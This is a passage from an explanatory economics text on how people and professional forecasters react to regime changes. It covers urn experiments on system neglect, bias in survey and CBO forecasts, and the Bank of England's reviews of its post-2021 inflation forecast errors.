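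A fitted model supports it more clearly. Massey and Wu assumed that subjects applied Bayes' rule to distorted values of the switch chance q and the signal ratio d, and estimated the distortion in each setting. Subjects treated switch chances of 2 and 20 per cent as if they were about 3.4 and 10 per cent, and signal ratios of 1.5 and 9 as if they were about 2.1 and 5.5. They noticed the differences between settings but responded to them far too little.

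Random error could produce a similar pattern, because it mostly makes answers too high when the correct answer is close to zero and too low when it is close to 100 per cent. So for the second study, Massey and Wu chose sequences of six balls for which the correct final answer was about 40, 50 or 60 per cent in every setting. For example, three red balls followed by three blue ones imply a 41 per cent probability of a switch when q is 5 per cent and d is 1.5. The sequence red, red, blue, red, blue, red implies almost exactly the same probability when q is 15 per cent and d is 4, but it looks much less like a change. The 32 students still tended to answer too high in stable, noisy settings and too low in unstable, precise ones. This pattern held in 23 of 27 comparisons between settings.

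In the third study, 50 students predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents for each correct prediction. They were right 64 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for Bayes' rule, and changed their predictions 42 per cent more often than the rule required. In the most stable and noisy setting, they first predicted blue when the Bayesian probability of a switch averaged only 11 per cent. In the least stable and most precise setting, they first did so when it averaged 90 per cent. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because in the precise setting a single blue ball lifts the probability from about 20 per cent to about 70, so even a perfect Bayesian would first predict blue at a probability well above 50 per cent.

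Overall, subjects therefore underreacted when they stated probabilities and overreacted when they chose colours. Massey and Wu suggest that people who state a probability start from their previous answer and adjust it too little, while people choosing between two colours can't make a small adjustment. Economic forecasters usually revise a number by a few tenths of a point, so the first study is probably the better guide to their behaviour, although none of the three studies involved professional forecasters.

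### What practice changed

Subjects in these studies faced a new setting in almost every trial, so they had little chance to get used to any one setting. In *Learning to detect change*, Li, Massey and Wu (2025) gave each of 240 students a single setting for 20 sequences and told them after each sequence when the urn had switched. System neglect weakened somewhat but did not disappear. In the last four sequences, 40 of 48 comparisons between settings still went in the predicted direction.

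The students earned $11.05 on average, while someone using Bayes' rule would have earned $12.95. Their earnings rose during the session, but the gap between their earnings and those of a Bayesian who saw the same draws did not reliably narrow overall. It narrowed significantly in only three of the 12 settings, all with a signal ratio of 9.

*Learning to Detect Change* (Li, Massey and Wu, 2013), an earlier working paper on the same experiment, reports that students at first treated a signal ratio of 9 as if it were about 3, and by the end as if it were about 6. They treated a 20 per cent chance of a switch as about 11 per cent at first and about 14 per cent later. They treated noisy signals and rare switches much the same throughout. Practice therefore reduced underreaction more than overreaction.

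This behaviour could come from a simple habit of adding a fixed number of points to the probability after each blue ball and subtracting a fixed number after each red one. Li and colleagues found that this rule comes close to Bayes' rule if the numbers suit the setting. The best addition is about 5 points when q is 2 per cent and d is 1.5, but 58 points when q is 20 per cent and d is 9. Someone who adds 25 points in both settings will overreact in the first and underreact in the second.

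The right numbers are hard to find because the rule that works best on one sequence may do badly on the next. For one sequence with a 10 per cent switch chance and a ratio of 3, the rule that was best in hindsight would have led to results ranging from a loss of 64 cents to a gain of 77 cents on the other sequences. Economic forecasters get much worse feedback than these students. They may live through only one or two major breaks in a career, and it can take years to find out whether a suspected break was real.

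### A rival explanation

Wang, Wu and Wu (2025) repeated the task with 30 people in a brain scanner (*Detecting Regime Shifts*, *eLife*). Subjects treated switch chances of 1 and 10 per cent as if they were 3.7 and 6.5 per cent, so a tenfold difference shrank to less than twofold. They treated signal ratios of 1.5 and 9 as about 2.0 and 3.5. The table shows what these average estimates imply after one blue ball. Its last column is calculated from the estimates and does not show subjects' actual answers.

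| Chance of a switch | Signal ratio | Bayesian answer | Answer implied by the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5 | 1.5% | 7% |
| 1% | 9 | 8% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 14% | 12% |
| 10% | 9 | 50% | 20% |

Subjects who were less sensitive to the switch chance were not reliably less sensitive to the signal ratio, so these may be two separate mistakes. The scans also suggest this, since sensitivity to the signal ratio was related to activity in a network of frontal and parietal regions, and sensitivity to the switch chance to activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. With only 30 subjects, these relations are tentative, and they don't explain why people misjudge either quantity.

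One reviewer of the final version of Wang, Wu and Wu's *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* argued, in comments *eLife* published with the paper, that other mechanisms could produce the same results. People may take in the numbers on the screen but pull them towards the average of those they have seen in the experiment. The average switch chance was about 5 per cent, and subjects behaved as if chances of 1, 5 and 10 per cent were 3.7, 5.2 and 6.5 per cent. The reviewer also suggested that people might move their answers towards 50 per cent, or might be bad at reasoning with numerical probabilities.

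Wang and colleagues replied that Massey and Wu had found the same pattern in median answers and in sequences with matched probabilities. Those checks are good evidence against random error, and the matched sequences are also evidence against shading towards 50 per cent. But neither check rules out a pull towards average settings. The experiment by Li and colleagues tests that explanation better, because each student saw only one setting and so had no average within the experiment to be drawn towards. The pattern appeared there too, though it was weaker than in Massey and Wu's first study. A pull towards the average may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

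Students may still have expected rates of change close to those they knew from ordinary life. If forecasters do the same, their errors will depend on their past experience as well as on the setting. Someone who has worked only in calm times would assume breaks are rarer than they are and underreact when one came.

### Why forecasters can still look slow

These experiments suggest that when breaks are rare and data are noisy, people tend to see changes that haven't happened. Professional forecasters who have just missed a break seem to make the opposite mistake: they fail to recognize a change that has happened, and their forecasts keep missing in the same direction for years.

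Part of the conflict arises because the experiments compare people's answers with Bayes' rule, while forecast errors are measured against what happened. In the first row of the table, an answer of 7 per cent is an overreaction by Bayes' rule, but it is far too low if the urn had switched. A history of breaks includes only the cases in which the switch happened, so even people who overreact will look slow in it, and their false alarms will be in the calm years it leaves out. This can't explain the whole conflict, because professional forecasters revised their forecasts of the US Treasury bill rate by too little on average over several decades, not only after a few chosen breaks.

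A calm economy can also have little noise. Breaks are rare, but a surprise stands out because little else is moving, so such an economy is closer to the second row of the table than to the first. With a 1 per cent switch chance and a ratio of 9, the Bayesian probability that a switch has happened is 8, 48 and 89 per cent after one, two and three blue balls in a row. Wang and colleagues' estimates imply answers of about 12, 38 and 70 per cent. A person with those parameters would react too much to the first surprise and too little to a run of them, which is much more like a forecaster who keeps missing after a break.

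Real signals can be even stronger. If the Bank of England's RMSE of 0.6 points for 2015–19 is a fair estimate of the noise, inflation two points above its old average is about 260 times as likely after a two-point shift as without one. With noise of 1.5 points, as in the example of Ruth and Omar, the ratio is only 2.4, and the laboratory results suggest that people would overreact. The conflict is therefore greatest for series that are noisy even in calm times.

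Forecasters also don't know the chance of a break or what the new regime would look like. Suppose the old urn is 40 per cent blue, and the new one is equally likely to be 60 or 20 per cent blue. The chance of drawing a blue ball from the new urn is then 40 per cent on average, the same as from the old one, so the first blue ball is no evidence of a switch. Two blue balls in a row are 1.25 times as likely if the switch happened at the start as if there was no switch. If the new urn were known to be 60 per cent blue, they would be 2.25 times as likely. A sensible forecaster who doesn't know which way things will change should therefore respond more slowly than Massey and Wu's subjects.

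That makes slow forecasts easier to defend, but it doesn't explain why people would make them. Someone who neglects the system would presumably neglect this complication too, and overreact even more. Ignorance is a better explanation if it stops people from considering a break at all. The experimenters told their subjects that the urn might switch, and Wang and colleagues' subjects then treated a 1 per cent chance as nearly 4 per cent. A forecaster who hasn't been warned might treat the chance of a change as zero, and then no amount of evidence would change their mind. None of these experiments tested this, and Massey and Wu leave how people work out unknown parameters to future research.

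Forecasters may also have reasons to hold back from announcing a change. Massey and Wu note that people with a stake in the old regime may be slower to accept a new one, and that changing course is often costly. Wrongly announcing a break can also hurt a forecaster's reputation more than missing a real one, since other forecasters usually miss it too. The experiments paid participants only for accuracy, so they can't measure the effect of reputation. But members of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters answer anonymously, and their Treasury bill forecasts were still biased. Reputation is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless members submit the same forecasts they publish elsewhere.

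Finally, a consensus can underreact even if each of its members overreacts. Suppose that average inflation rises by 2 points, and each of 40 forecasters observes the rise with private noise. The noise is large enough that each should revise their forecast by half of the rise they observe, but each revises it by 60 per cent. The noise largely cancels out in the average, so the consensus rises by about 1.2 points, although the forecasters' combined information would have justified a rise of nearly 2.

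This explanation works only if forecasters have different information. In Massey and Wu's second study, everyone saw the same balls, and the median answer was still too high in stable, noisy settings. Professional forecasters share most of their data, so averaging may hide less of their overreaction than it does in the example. Averaging doesn't make the individual forecasters unbiased either. In the example, their errors also average +0.8 points, because even a forecaster who overreacts to one noisy signal doesn't move far enough to match a real shift.

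## What decades of professional forecasts show

Panels of professional forecasters have made forecasts for decades, including during some large changes in the economy. Their errors differ a great deal between interest rates, growth and inflation, so any correction for a forecast's usual bias would depend on which of these it predicts.

### Interest rates

The interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills fell from about 15 per cent in the third quarter of 1981 to about 1.6 per cent at the end of 2019. Through most of that decline, the panel of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters predicted rates that were too high. The table gives Farmer and colleagues' figures for the errors in the panel's mean forecast. The last column is the fraction of an error that carried over, on average, to the next non-overlapping forecast.

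| Quarters ahead | Average error (points) | Standard error | Carried over to the next error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −0.34 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 3 | −0.52 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 4 | −0.70 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

All four average errors are more than three standard errors from zero, and they are larger than the fall in rates alone would produce. Rates fell by about 0.35 points a year, so a forecaster who always predicted no change would have had an average four-quarter error of about −0.35. The panel's average error was twice that, so it was forecasting an average rise of about a third of a point a year while rates fell by about the same amount. Forecasters who expected rates to return to a higher normal level would make this kind of error.

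Some of the bias comes from 2009 to 2015, when the Federal Reserve's target for its policy rate was at or below 0.25 per cent. With rates that close to zero, a forecast could hardly fall far below the actual rate, so nearly every large error was an overestimate.

The forecasters did follow the data. Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a test for this in 1969, which regresses the outcome on the forecast:

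y_{t+h} = α + βF_t + u_{t+h}

Here F_t is the forecast made at time t for h periods ahead. If β is 1, outcomes move one for one with forecasts. For the Treasury bill rate, Farmer and colleagues estimate a β of 0.97 at one quarter ahead and 0.86 at four. The panel knew the approximate level of rates but mispredicted how they would change.

### Growth

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has a very different record. Farmer and colleagues evaluated its projections of US output growth from 1976 to 2019.

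| Years ahead | Average error (points) | Standard error | β in the Mincer-Zarnowitz test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.27 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −0.27 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.62 | 0.53 | −0.42 |
| 5 | −0.52 | 0.49 | −0.43 |

None of these average errors is clearly different from zero, but averaging over the whole period hides two long runs of errors in opposite directions. Productivity growth accelerated in the late 1990s, and the economy grew by more than 4 per cent a year from 1997 to 2000. The CBO's projections were repeatedly too low during those years and repeatedly too high after the 2008 financial crisis.

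The last column shows that three years ahead, growth was no more likely to be high when the CBO had projected high growth than when it had projected low growth. At four and five years, high projections tended to come before low growth. This could happen if the CBO expected the economy to catch up quickly after a slump and it didn't. Fortune (2025) reports that the CBO does not forecast recessions and that its estimates generally return to an average.

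The two runs of errors would have been hard to recognise at the time. CBO (2026) puts the chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5 and 3.9 per cent at about two-thirds, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 1.7 points for a one-year error. If errors are independent, the average error over n years has a standard deviation of 1.7/√n points. It would therefore take about 12 years of data for a one-point rise in trend growth to equal twice that standard deviation. Economists usually date the productivity acceleration from about 1995 to 2004, so it was over before annual growth figures alone could have confirmed it. The CBO now projects average growth of 1.8 per cent a year from 2027 to 2036. If that were a point too low for the whole decade, annual growth figures might still not clearly show it. Forecasters have other evidence, such as productivity and investment data, but those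 series are noisy too.

### Recessions and recoveries

Forecasters also miss most recessions a year ahead, and this accounts for much of the apparent optimism in growth forecasts. *The conceptual underpinnings of forecast errors*, a World Bank review, describes research by An and colleagues on short-term growth projections from the major institutions and the private sector. They found that projections made at the same time for the same country tended to be similar across forecasters, and were unbiased on average once they excluded recessions.

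Dovern and Jannsen (2015), in *Systematic Errors in Growth Expectations over the Business Cycle*, tracked errors month by month in consensus forecasts for 19 advanced economies from 1990 to 2013. Each year has 24 monthly forecasts, from January of the year before to December of that year. They defined a recession year as one in which output fell, and a recovery year as the first year of growth after that.

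Over all years and horizons, growth was on average 0.4 percentage points lower than forecast. In expansion years the average error was only −0.1. In recession years growth fell short of the forecast by about 2 points more than in other years, and in recovery years it exceeded the forecast by about half a point.

When a recession was deep enough to make annual output fall, forecasts made before it started overestimated that year's growth by 3 to 4 percentage points. They began to improve about three months into the recession but were still more than a point too high after a year. In milder recessions, the error was about one point and had disappeared after about nine months. Forecasters also became more pessimistic about the recovery as a deep recession went on, and a year into the recovery they were still underestimating growth.

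Some of this would happen to any forecaster. Dovern and Jannsen use a simple model in which nobody can foresee a recession. The US economy was in recession in about 14 per cent of quarters from 1950 to 2014. If growth is 4 points lower in a recession, a forecaster who wants the smallest squared error will always predict 0.14 × 4 = 0.56 points less than growth in an expansion. The errors of this forecast will be +0.56 in expansions and −3.44 in recessions, and will average zero. A forecaster who always predicts the more likely state, an expansion, will have errors of zero in expansions and −4 in recessions, with an average of −0.56.

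At horizons of up to a year, real forecasts look more like the second forecaster's. That strategy may be reasonable if clients judge forecasters mainly on ordinary years. Neither strategy explains why forecasts at longer horizons were too high even for expansion years, by about 0.3 points at 24 months.

Missing a recession a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that forecasters anchored on a past regime. Slow correction after the recession has started is better evidence, but forecasters may also be slow because official output data arrive late. The largest errors come from recessions that turned out to be deep, and forecasters couldn't know that at first.

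Dovern and Jannsen also tested a more direct link between regime change and forecast bias. Earlier research by Roy Batchelor suggested that growth forecasts were biased in countries where trend growth had changed, because forecasters were still learning the new trend. Dovern and Jannsen found that the relationship between trend changes and bias no longer held when they looked only at expansion years. In their sample, at least, slow learning about trend growth doesn't explain why some countries' forecasts were more biased than others.

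### Do forecasters revise enough?

In 2015 Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko popularised a test that regresses forecast errors on forecast revisions. A positive coefficient β on the revision means that forecasters underreacted. If the constant α is zero, the outcome differs from the old forecast by (1 + β) times the revision on average, so forecasters made only 1/(1 + β) of the revision they needed.

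For the Treasury bill rate, Farmer and colleagues estimate a β of 0.23 at one quarter ahead, 0.34 at two and 0.62 at three, which implies that the panel made about 81, 75 and 62 per cent of the necessary revision. The CBO's growth projections show no clear underreaction or overreaction up to three years ahead, but strong overreaction at four years (β of −1.63) and five (−1.46). A β below −1 means that growth tended to move in the opposite direction to the revision, so the CBO would have done better not to revise those projections.

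Coibion and Gorodnichenko argued that rational forecasters could produce a positive β if their information about the economy was noisy. Each forecaster should then give a new signal only partial weight, and the average of their forecasts will respond too slowly. Farmer and colleagues doubt that this explains the interest-rate forecasts, since professional forecasters follow the news constantly and can observe the Treasury bill rate exactly. They propose instead that forecasters learn slowly how persistent changes in rates are.

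*Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own news, while the consensus underreacts. Both can happen if forecasters have different information, as in the earlier example of 40 forecasters. Each should have revised by half of the rise they observed, but revised by 60 per cent. That gives a β of (0.5 − 0.6)/0.6 ≈ −0.17 for an individual and about (1 − 0.6)/0.6 ≈ +0.67 for the consensus.

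Interest rates are an exception. When Farmer and colleagues ran the test on individual forecasts of the Treasury bill rate, they found less underreaction than in the consensus, but no overreaction. Averaging explains part of the consensus result, but most individual forecasters also underreacted.

### Disagreement that lasts

If forecasters disagreed only because they had seen different data, their long-range forecasts should be close together. Suppose that inflation closes half the gap to its long-run average each year. Two forecasters agree that the average is 2 per cent, but one thinks current inflation is 2 per cent and the other thinks it is 3. Their forecasts for three years ahead differ by only 0.125 percentage points. Now suppose they agree about current inflation, but one thinks the long-run average is 2 per cent and the other thinks it is 3. Their forecasts for three years ahead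 then differ by 0.875 percentage points.

Real forecasters look more like the second pair. In research that Farmer and colleagues cite, Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann found in 2010 that forecasters disagree most about the long run and that their disagreement persists. They argued that it comes from different priors, not different information.

Later work suggests that forecasters also differ in how they think the economy works. *Forecast Disagreement about Long-run Macroeconomic Relationships* (Kuang, Tang and colleagues, 2022) tested whether professionals use the long-run links between economic series that standard growth models imply. It found that most did not, and that forecasters differed widely. Information still matters, since *How Do We Learn About the Long Run?* (Crump, Eusepi and colleagues, 2025) reports direct evidence that forecasters use models with several variables and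 have imperfect information about the current state of the economy.

If members of a panel keep disagreeing, some of them may have a prior that fits the new regime better than the consensus does. But we can't tell from the disagreement who they are in advance, and a forecaster who was right after the last break may have had a prior that happened to fit it.

### Biases that change

Correcting for a bias found in one period may not improve forecasts in the next. Zarnowitz reported in 1984 that about 70 per cent of individual inflation forecasts failed a test for bias, compared with about 20 per cent for real output, according to *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting and structural change. Most inflation forecasts since the late 1960s had been too low. A forecaster who kept raising their forecasts to correct for this would have done badly when inflation fell in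 the 1980s.

Underreaction is also unstable over time. Frydman and Tabor (2025) ran the Coibion-Gorodnichenko test on US inflation forecasts from different periods, and Tabor describes the results in *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* β was 1.117 (standard error 0.595) for the 1970s and 0.072 (standard error 0.139) for 1980 to 2019. It was positive again in 2020 and 2021, but that period has only eight observations. The underreaction found in the full sample seems to come mainly from a few years of high inflation.

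Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), studied 24 individual members of the US survey who each had more than 50 usable inflation forecasts between 1969 and 2014. Over the full period, 14 of them showed neither bias nor any relation between errors and revisions, which seems to favour rationality. But when Frydman and Stillwagon allowed α and β to change at different dates, they found a break in at least one of them for all 24 forecasters. α changed for 23 and β for 15.

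The number of breaks depends on the method. A more common test, which forces α and β to change at the same time, found breaks for only 13 of the 24. Searching many possible dates in such short records may also flag unusual quarters as breaks, and Frydman and Stillwagon acknowledge that three of the changes in β could be outliers.

Researchers also disagree about when the consensus underreacted. Stillwagon (2026), as summarised in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, tested for breaks in forecasts from 1969 to 2016 and found underreaction only after 1999. Frydman and Tabor found it mainly in the 1970s. The two papers use different samples and methods, but their disagreement still makes the bias hard to rely on. Stillwagon did find that individual forecasters overreacted in every period, so that error may be more persistent.

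Frydman and his co-authors conclude that forecasters face changes nobody could have foreseen or assigned a probability to. The breaks are consistent with that conclusion but don't prove it, because rational forecasters can produce similar breaks in an economy that moves between familiar regimes.

A bias may also depend on the state of the economy. *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* describes a 2025 paper by Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita, which found that the European Central Bank's inflation forecasts were unbiased on average, but 0.10 to 0.37 percentage points too low when inflation was above about 1.8 per cent, even with the surge of 2021 and 2022 left out. A forecaster could correct for this bias without assuming it is constant, but would still have to assume that the threshold won't change.

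### Can forecasters correct for a known bias?

Knowing about a bias helps a forecaster only if they could have measured it at the time and it then continued. Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, tested this for US forecasts. At each date they estimated the bias from earlier data only, starting with at least 40 quarters, and used it to correct the next forecast. They compared the squared errors of the corrected and original forecasts. The table shows results for consensus forecasts three quarters ahead, with a minus sign where the correction helped.

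| Variable | Change in mean squared error after correcting for average bias | Change after correcting for underreaction or overreaction |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | +41.6% | +2.3% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | +7.3% | −1.5% |
| Output growth | +4.0% | +11.9% |
| Unemployment | +2.9% | +25.1% |
| Three-month Treasury yield | −12.9% | −18.1% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −29.5% | +0.1% |
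| Baa corporate bond yield | −40.2% | −5.2% |

For most economic variables, the corrections made the forecasts worse. For example, forecasters cut their growth forecasts during the pandemic in 2020, and a correction for underreaction would have cut them further, but the economy then recovered faster than the original forecasts had predicted. The correction slightly improved forecasts of consumer prices, but that gain came largely from 2021 and 2022, and between 2007 and 2020 it made them worse. Using only the latest 40 quarters to estimate the bias didn't help, because the estimates became noisier.

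Interest rates were the main exception. Eva and Winkler attribute this to the long decline in rates, which forecasters kept underestimating. The other durable error they found was that individual forecasts were too far from the consensus for every variable they tested, so a forecaster who had been above last period's consensus tended to be too high. Correcting for this reduced the mean squared error by about 3 per cent for consumer price inflation and 6 per cent for output growth. The correction moves individual forecasts closer to the panel's, so it does not remove an error that the whole panel shares.

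Adjusting forecasts for a known bias is risky because the size of the bias is only an estimate. Subtracting that estimate removes the square of the true bias from the mean squared error but adds the variance of the estimate. If the average error of −0.70 for the Treasury bill rate is the true bias, the correction removes 0.70² = 0.49 and adds 0.19² ≈ 0.04. On the same assumption, correcting CBO growth projections four years ahead removes 0.62² ≈ 0.38 and adds 0.53² ≈ 0.28, even with more than 40 years of data. With half as much data, the correction would add about 0.56 and would probably make the projections less accurate.

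The second problem is that the bias may reverse. Suppose a forecaster has corrected for a bias of −0.70 points and the true bias becomes +0.70. The correction then doubles the average error to 1.4 points. It lowers squared error by 0.49 while the old bias lasts and raises it by 1.47 (1.4² − 0.7²) after the bias reverses, so it reduces expected squared error only if the chance of a reversal is below one in four. Correcting by half as much raises that limit to about three in eight.

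The interest-rate exception has the same weakness. It comes from a period when rates mostly fell, and the correction that worked was to lower every forecast. US short-term rates then rose from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5 per cent in 2023. During that rise, the same correction would have made any forecast that was already too low less accurate.

More elaborate methods may do better. Eva and Winkler cite a 2022 paper by Bianchi, Ludvigson and Ma, who used a machine-learning algorithm and only earlier data to improve on professional forecasts of growth and inflation. Simple statistical models are less promising. *Robust Inference under Time-Varying Volatility* finds that the US survey was more accurate than benchmark models in most cases from 1969 to 2017, though its advantage seemed to weaken considerably after the Great Moderation.

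### Limits of the evidence

These panels contain few regime changes. The Treasury bill record starts just as rates peaked, so it includes one long decline and none of the long rise before it. Dovern and Jannsen's sample has 45 recessions, but many were part of the global slump of 2008 and 2009, so they are not independent tests of forecasters.

Overlapping forecasts also make the samples look larger than they are. A four-quarter forecast from January and another from April cover three of the same quarters, so a surprise in any of those quarters affects both. The 154 quarters of Treasury bill forecasts contain only about 38 separate four-quarter periods, and the CBO's 44 years contain fewer than nine separate five-year periods. Researchers adjust their standard errors for the overlap, but this doesn't increase the number of separate periods.

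Dovern and Jannsen measured forecast errors against the first official figures for each year, because they think forecasters try to predict those. When they used revised figures instead, the systematic errors looked larger, especially in expansions. Some of the apparent forecaster bias in revised data therefore comes from the revisions themselves.

Finally, most of these tests assume that forecasters want the smallest possible squared error. CBO (2026) says it aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law. If large falls in output are more likely than equally large rises, the middle outcome will be above the mean, and CBO would look too optimistic on average even if it met its aim exactly. Its projections also depend on laws that Congress may change. For example, CBO (2025) had to assume that a $40,000 limit on deductions for state and local taxes would fall to $10,000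 after 2029. If Congress extends the higher limit, part of the error will come from that assumption and not from misreading the economy.

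## How official reviews explain forecast errors

Survey records show the size and direction of forecast errors but seldom their causes. Institutions that publish forecasts can look for causes, because they still have the models, inputs and judgements behind each forecast. The Bank of England has done this in unusual detail since UK inflation peaked in October 2022. It commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, which came out in April 2024, and its staff published their own *Forecast Evaluation Report* in January 2026.

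Reviewers can test a forecast against simple alternatives, split an error into parts, rerun the model with the correct inputs, regress errors on a suspected cause, or reconstruct what forecasters were thinking. None of these methods easily distinguishes an unforeseeable shock from a change in how the economy works.

### Was the forecast worse than it needed to be?

A large error can come from a poor forecast or from a year that nobody could have predicted well. Evaluators therefore compare a forecast with a simple alternative for the same dates. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed the standard test of whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. It uses the gap between the losses from the two forecasts at each date:

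d_t = L(e_{A,t}) − L(e_{B,t})

DM = d̄ / √(V/T)

L is a loss function, such as the squared or absolute error. The average gap is d̄, T is the number of forecasts, and V is an estimate of the variance of d that allows for correlation between neighbouring errors. If the two forecasts are equally accurate, DM should be close to zero.

In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) applied the test to the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023. She compared them with a random walk, which predicts that inflation will stay at its latest value, and with an autoregressive model, which predicts inflation from its own recent values. When she split the period in half, each half had only 20 quarters, so she required a DM value beyond ±2.57 for significance at the 5 per cent level, instead of the usual ±1.96.

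The Bank's errors were generally smaller than those of the two benchmark models. From 2019 to 2023, its forecasts for four quarters ahead missed by 2.4 points on average, against 3.1 for the random walk and 2.8 for the autoregressive model. Measured by absolute errors, the Bank significantly outperformed the random walk at every horizon and the autoregressive model up to four quarters ahead. The evidence is weaker for squared errors, because a few quarters dominate them. At eight quarters ahead, the Bank's largest error, 8.8 points, accounts for roughly a fifth of its total squared error over the five years.

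The choice of loss function also depends on which errors a central bank most wants to avoid. Coroneo tried the function exp(αe) − αe − 1, which treats errors in the two directions differently. With α at 0.5, a forecast 2 points too low has a loss of 0.72, while one 2 points too high has a loss of 0.37. A bank with those preferences would rationally publish forecasts a little too high on average, and they would fail a standard test for bias.

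Bank staff made similar comparisons for 2015 to 2025 and found no alternative that would have outperformed the Bank's forecasts. They concluded that much of the loss of accuracy since the pandemic came from a more volatile economy rather than specific faults in the Bank's methods. The table gives the average inflation errors of the Bank's forecasts and of the autoregressive model its staff used as a benchmark.

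| Years ahead | Bank, 2015–19 | Bank, 2022–25 | Autoregressive model, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | +1.9 | +3.3 |
| 2 | +0.1 | +3.9 | +3.9 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +3.8 | +4.0 |

At two and three years ahead, the model's errors were about as large as the Bank's and in the same direction. Bank of England staff see this as a sign that unusual shocks caused the bias. But they estimated the model on data that start in 1997, and inflation stayed close to 2 per cent for most of the period before the surge. Like the equilibrium-correcting models described earlier, it forecasts a return to the old average. It would have produced a run of positive errors after either a large temporary shock or a permanent rise in average inflation, so its errors don't show which one happened.

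The random walk is a more informative benchmark because it has no long-run average to return to. In Coroneo's figures, the random walk's errors four quarters ahead ranged from +8.6 percentage points as inflation rose to −5.8 as it fell. That pattern fits a temporary surge better than a lasting shift to a much higher average. Inflation was back at 2 per cent in May 2024 (Kanngiesser and Willems, 2024, *Forecast accuracy and efficiency at the Bank of England*), although it rose again in 2025. A forecaster who in late 2022 had stopped expecting a return to low inflation would soon have made forecasts that were too high.

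Over 2019 to 2023, the Bank's forecasts for four quarters ahead had an average error of +1.36 points and the random walk's had an average error of +1.37, but this similarity means little. A random walk's errors add up to the difference between inflation in the last few quarters of the sample and inflation in the few quarters before it began. The random walk's average error was positive because the sample ended before inflation had come all the way down.

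One of the Bank's benchmarks, its main economic model COMPASS run without any staff judgement, would have had errors about 10 per cent smaller than the published forecasts at two and three years ahead. However, Bank staff tested a version of COMPASS with an improved treatment of energy prices, which they began using in February 2025. They estimated it using only the data available at each date, but they designed it after seeing the surge.

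Bank staff tested whether forecasts were efficient by regressing outcomes on forecasts (the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression). If forecasts are efficient, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. For inflation, staff could reject efficiency only for forecasts three years ahead. Those forecasts usually stay close to the 2 per cent target, so the estimated slope depends heavily on the few that moved away from it. Forecasts of output, wages and unemployment failed several efficiency tests, which suggests that staff could have made better use of the information they had.

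### Splitting an error into parts

Statistical tests can detect a bias without explaining it. To look for an explanation, reviewers separate the error into parts. Let f(z) be the forecast that a model produces from assumed inputs z, and let z* be the inputs as they turned out. If y₁ is the first official figure for the outcome and y* is the revised figure, then:

y* − f(z) = (y* − y₁) + [f(z*) − f(z)] + [y₁ − f(z*)]

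The terms on the right are the effect of data revisions, the effect of wrong conditioning assumptions, and a remainder. The remainder includes model faults and later shocks that were not among the model's inputs, and the equation can't separate them.

The UK's statistics office does not revise its inflation figures, so the first term is zero for inflation, but it can be large for output. Since August 2021, the Bank's estimates of growth over the year to the current quarter have had an average error of zero against the first official figures and +0.9 points against figures published up to three years later. The statistics office's upward revisions account for all of this apparent bias.

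Wrong conditioning assumptions had large effects from 2021 to 2023. The Bank's August 2021 forecast used financial markets' expectation that Bank Rate, its policy interest rate, would rise by 0.45 percentage points. The Bank raised it by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. The same forecast assumed a gas price for the third quarter of 2022 that was 77 per cent below the actual price.

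Some of the wrong inputs behind the Bank of England's forecast errors were conventions that the Bank could have changed, although reviewers often treat errors from wrong inputs as outside the forecaster's control. In February 2021 the Bank followed its usual rule of assuming only announced government policy, so its unemployment forecast left out an extension of the scheme that paid furloughed workers' wages. Bernanke (2024), *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, points out that people widely expected the extension and that the government announced it shortly afterwards. Unemployment then came in well below the forecast.

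Something similar happened in August 2022, when the Bank forecast inflation of 13.1 per cent for the last quarter of the year and the outcome was 10.8 per cent. The forecast did not include the cap on household energy prices that the government announced the next month. It also assumed that gas prices would stay very high after the first few months. The Bank published an alternative scenario in which gas prices fell in line with futures prices, and in November it adopted futures prices for its main forecast. Actual prices fell even faster than futures prices had implied.

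### Rerunning the forecast with the right inputs

Reviewers estimate the second term of the equation with a counterfactual rerun, in which they feed the actual inputs into a model and see how much closer the forecast comes to the outcome. Bank staff did this for the August 2021 forecast, which had inflation peaking at 4.0 per cent at the end of that year and returning towards 2 per cent by the end of 2023. In the last quarter of 2022, inflation was 8.2 percentage points above that forecast.

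| Source of the error | Points | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | Rerun with a 2025 model |
| Global export prices, usual effect | Almost 1 | Rerun with the 2021 models |
| Global export prices, extra effect | About 2 | Staff estimate from the breakdown of inflation |
| Not accounted for above | About 1 | Subtraction |

Bank staff attribute about half of the peak error to energy prices and most of the rest to other global factors. The unexplained part is probably somewhat larger than 1 point, because the unexpected rise in Bank Rate should have reduced inflation.

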